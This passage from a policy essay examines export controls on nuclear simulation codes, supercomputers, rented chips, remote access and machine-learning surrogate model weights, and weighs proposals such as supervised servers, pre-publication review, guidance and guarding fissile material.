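General neutron codes come close to meeting this definition. An international collaboration that formed around CERN, the European physics laboratory, developed Geant4. France has TRIPOLI-4, Finland has Serpent and Japan has PHITS, although their owners attach their own conditions. Timothy Valentine, RSICC's director, told FedScoop that Russia has codes similar to MCNP. OpenMC began in the United States, but anyone abroad can download it. Gorwitz and colleagues reported that Iranian researchers were already modifying open-source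 codes.

Research on surrogates is international too. NOVA, the method that fits a network's last layer to known equations, came mainly from researchers in Singapore. Foreign engineers can also read the American papers, and Gonzales and colleagues released their data, software and training settings. American controls on civil surrogates would stop few of these engineers from building their own.

Defenders of controls reply that the legal definition also requires comparable quality. Valentine said that many codes with similar capability lack MCNP's validation and computing features. Finding, learning and checking a substitute also takes time, so a control that eventually fails can still be useful for the delay it causes, though how useful is hard to say. When Commerce argued in the 1990s that controls should start above the level of foreign availability, the government's arms control agency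 objected that officials had difficulty determining that level.

This reply does little to justify controls on surrogates of storage casks, because anyone can check a substitute code against published benchmark experiments. It is much stronger for surrogates of weapons conditions, because no foreign website offers the nuclear test results needed for such a check.

### Supercomputer controls

The United States has tried to limit foreign weapons simulation before, by restricting the sale of fast computers. In 1984 it began coordinating its controls with Japan, its main competitor in the field. A speaker at a later U.S. Senate hearing explained that countries that cannot test their weapons need simulations to maintain and improve them, and that powerful computers help with this.

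The January 1996 export rules set limits on computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A company selling to Russia or China needed a licence for any machine above 7,000 MTOPS, and from 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer raised military or proliferation concerns. Exporters therefore had to know who their customers were. GAO (1998) mentions 17 computers that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally.

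In June 1998 the Department of Energy finished a study of how such machines would help foreign weapons programmes. It found that the benefit depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether the country had good test data:

- China stood to gain the most, especially if all nuclear testing stopped.
- India and Pakistan could make better use of fast computers than before, because they had just carried out tests.
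- Russia would gain less, because it already had so much test experience.
- A new nuclear state could probably produce only simple designs, for which personal computers were adequate.

By this account, the controls did least against new nuclear states. The study also supports the view that data matter more than computing power.

The controls did have some force at the time. GAO found in 1998 that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, that their few foreign competitors faced similar rules, and that countries such as China could not freely buy powerful machines elsewhere. Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective. The licensing limit had risen to 28,000 MTOPS, but people could link ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000. According to a Livermore analysis, ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". An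 Indian facility that Commerce had listed as a proliferation risk was advertising its own cluster design.

Los Alamos officials told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The controls may therefore have continued to slow foreign laboratories even after those laboratories could reach the same speeds.

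The Commerce Department later targeted particular buyers. In February 2015, it put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because the university had used American parts in two supercomputers that officials believed were used for nuclear explosive work (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2015). The university kept buying, using another name and four unlisted addresses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019).

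In October 2022 the government also restricted advanced chips and anything destined for a supercomputer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites the role of such hardware in developing weapons of mass destruction. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes Commerce's explanation, which specifically mentions Chinese nuclear weapons development. There seems to be no public estimate of how long any of these measures delayed a weapons programme.

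### Whether surrogates weaken the case for computing limits

Clusters exceeded the limit of 2000 by a factor of two and a half, but a surrogate can reduce the computing needed by a much larger factor. For the planned European fusion plant that Cao and colleagues studied, a Monte Carlo run takes about 1,600 times as much computing as their network to reach the same accuracy. Someone who already has the trained weights could therefore use 0.1 per cent as many computers as someone running the Monte Carlo code and still get answers faster.

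A limit on computing power still delays a laboratory that has to train its own surrogate, but much less than it used to. Suppose the laboratory wants to compare 10,000 designs and its simulation code takes a day per run. Running the code for every design would take 27 years, or 2.7 years on a computer ten times faster. Denying the laboratory the faster computer therefore delays it by nearly 25 years. If 500 runs are enough to train a surrogate, they take 500 days on the laboratory's own computer and 50 days on the faster one, so the control delays it by about 15 months.

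In practice, a surrogate would save less computing than this, because problems with many changing inputs need more training runs and the laboratory would have to check the best designs with the full code. Limits on computing also suit general-purpose models better than surrogates, since a company needs thousands of chips to train a leading model. But the old reasoning assumed that a weapons laboratory would need a fast computer for as long as it had questions to answer, and with a surrogate it needs one mainly at the beginning.

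### The November 2026 rule on rented computers

Controls on chip exports left a gap because Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

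The US Commerce Department issued its remote-computing rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around chip controls. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

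Morrison Foerster explain that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across data centres that work as one. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000}=750\ \text{chips}$$

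If Gonzales and colleagues' eight graphics processors had been H100s, they would have used about 1 per cent of the limit. The rule could slow a Chinese company training a large language model but would not affect one training a small physics surrogate.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January. Commerce sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, so the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent there, except those for qualifying American-owned buyers.

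Commerce's interim final rule narrows its earlier position on remote access but does not completely overturn it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A foreign engineer who queries a surrogate model on an American server is usually still outside the Commerce controls.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered amending export control law to cover remote access. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) notes that the Export Control Reform Act does not explicitly address it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network if the Secretary decided that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

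The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the legislation tracker The Lobby (*Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which had held a bipartisan companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), since December. The Senate had not passed the House bill by mid-November 2026, and the bill will lapse if the Senate does not act before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

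The Act would give Commerce clearer power over hosted surrogates but would not automatically restrict any. Commerce would first need authority over the surrogate as an item, which it lacks for published surrogates. The bill's definition is also broad, requiring only that the foreign person and the item be in different places. Read literally, it could cover a foreign student in Michigan who uses a server in Tennessee.

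Enforcement would depend on operators knowing who their users are. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' nationality, according to HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm. The proposed Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Such reports could expose a customer who rents thousands of chips under a false name, but a few hundred short reactor calculations would probably attract no attention.

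### Policing weights

A surrogate model's file can be as small as a phone photo, and it can be emailed without passing through customs. Physical goods are hard to track too, even chips, which come in crates from a handful of makers. The U.S. Commerce Department, for example, began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the criminal case was still open in November 2026.

Recognising the file is also difficult. A user can rename it, store its numbers in another format or train it a little further, after which it no longer matches the original. A copy trained on the surrogate's outputs has new weights. To identify a suspect file, inspectors would have to know what problem it solves, run it and compare its predictions with those of the original.

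Once a model's weights are public, the owner can delete the official copy but not the copies that other people have downloaded. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone posted them online for anyone to download.

Rules on weights can still influence universities, companies and national laboratories, which employ export officers and could lose contracts. These institutions also have many of the people who can build a good surrogate. The rules have almost no effect once the weights are released.

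Keeping a model on its owner's server and controlling its answers avoids the problem of lost files. The operator can refuse dangerous requests and limit how many questions each customer asks. In October 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed that NIST, the American standards agency, write guidance against distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the proposal as a response to Chinese copying of American models. Such defences are designed to detect millions of exchanges with a chatbot. They would be much less useful for protecting a surrogate, because the few hundred questions needed to copy one look like an ordinary design study.

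### Four proposals

If a doctoral student at an American university trained a surrogate on MCNP runs of a new reactor core and wanted to publish the weights with her thesis, officials could handle her case in several ways.

The university could keep the weights on a supervised server and let approved users send queries to the surrogate. RSICC's secure server provides this kind of access to MCNP. It has no connection to the rest of Oak Ridge's network, offers only compiled programs, accepts only text files, and keeps a copy of all inputs and outputs. Valentine thought it unlikely that anyone would attempt illicit work where staff could review it all.

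Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, told FedScoop that MCNP can support some calculations relevant to weapons design, though it is not a complete design tool, and that the less available it is, the better. He wanted the government to identify uses where access would make a dramatic difference to health and safety. About a year after the server opened in 2014, only 80 people had access to it.

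Keeping a surrogate on a supervised server has another weakness, because a user can save its outputs and train a copy on them. The student would also lose the main benefit of publication, since other researchers could not examine her model's weights.

Reviewing a model file before publication makes sense when nobody can recall it afterwards. The nearest existing arrangement is an executive order of 2 June 2026, under which developers of some advanced AI systems may give the government up to 30 days to examine them before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order creates no licensing requirement, but questions how voluntary the process is when the government can follow it with export controls.

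A student could probably wait 30 days for a review, but if every civil surrogate needed one, officials would soon have a long queue of harmless models and little time for the few that mattered. A compulsory review would be more workable if it covered only surrogates trained on classified data or on specified sensitive conditions.

Officials could exempt any surrogate below a stated limit, but choosing what to measure is difficult. Presidents changed the export limits on computers five times between 1993 and August 2000, and by then government experts considered the measure used, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), invalid. A limit on file size or training computation would exempt the student's network, but it would also exempt a small network trained on weapons simulations.

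A limit based on materials and physical conditions would separate these two cases. To set it, the government would have to study where the danger begins. GAO complained in 1998 that, for its limits on computers, the government had studied this only for nuclear weapons, and it finished that study more than two years after the limits took effect. A weapons laboratory would also have to test borderline surrogates, because the answers needed to check them are classified.

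The Energy Department could state that model weights trained on publishable civil results have the same classification and export status as those results, and that weights trained on classified runs stay classified until a reviewer clears them. The student and her university's export officer could then settle her case in an afternoon. The department would have to keep part of the guidance secret, because a precise list of sensitive conditions would help a weapons designer.

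Guidance costs little and would prevent honest mistakes, though it would not stop a thief. It would also make a narrow review easier to run, since researchers would know which surrogates to submit. Guidance and a narrow review together look more promising than a computing threshold or a server for every surrogate.

### Guarding materials instead

Some specialists think limits on information are the wrong tool. The Commerce Department made a similar argument about computers in 1998, when it told GAO that computers were not a "choke point" for military production and that many security applications could run on machines too common to control. GAO was not persuaded, partly because Commerce offered little research to support its claim and the Defense Department disagreed.

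Comparing files with fissile material makes the argument more convincing. Inspectors can visit the plants that make plutonium and highly enriched uranium, weigh the product, seal the containers and count them again later. A stolen container will be missing from that count, whereas copying a surrogate leaves the original in place. Guarding the material also has little effect on civil engineers, while restrictions on codes affect students and companies in dozens of countries. John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student, drew the same conclusion in the 1970s.

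Guards can protect nuclear material from thieves, but they cannot stop a government from using material it owns. The United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of plutonium, but Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and later withdrew. A country that has enriched uranium for its reactors may only need to decide to build weapons, and help with weapon design would then matter more.

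The critics' case is therefore strongest against restricting general codes and civil surrogates, which have many substitutes, and against relying on information controls to stop small groups, which cannot make fissile material. Their case against protecting test data and the surrogates trained on them is weak, because civil engineers need neither and a government that already has fissile material could not easily get them elsewhere.
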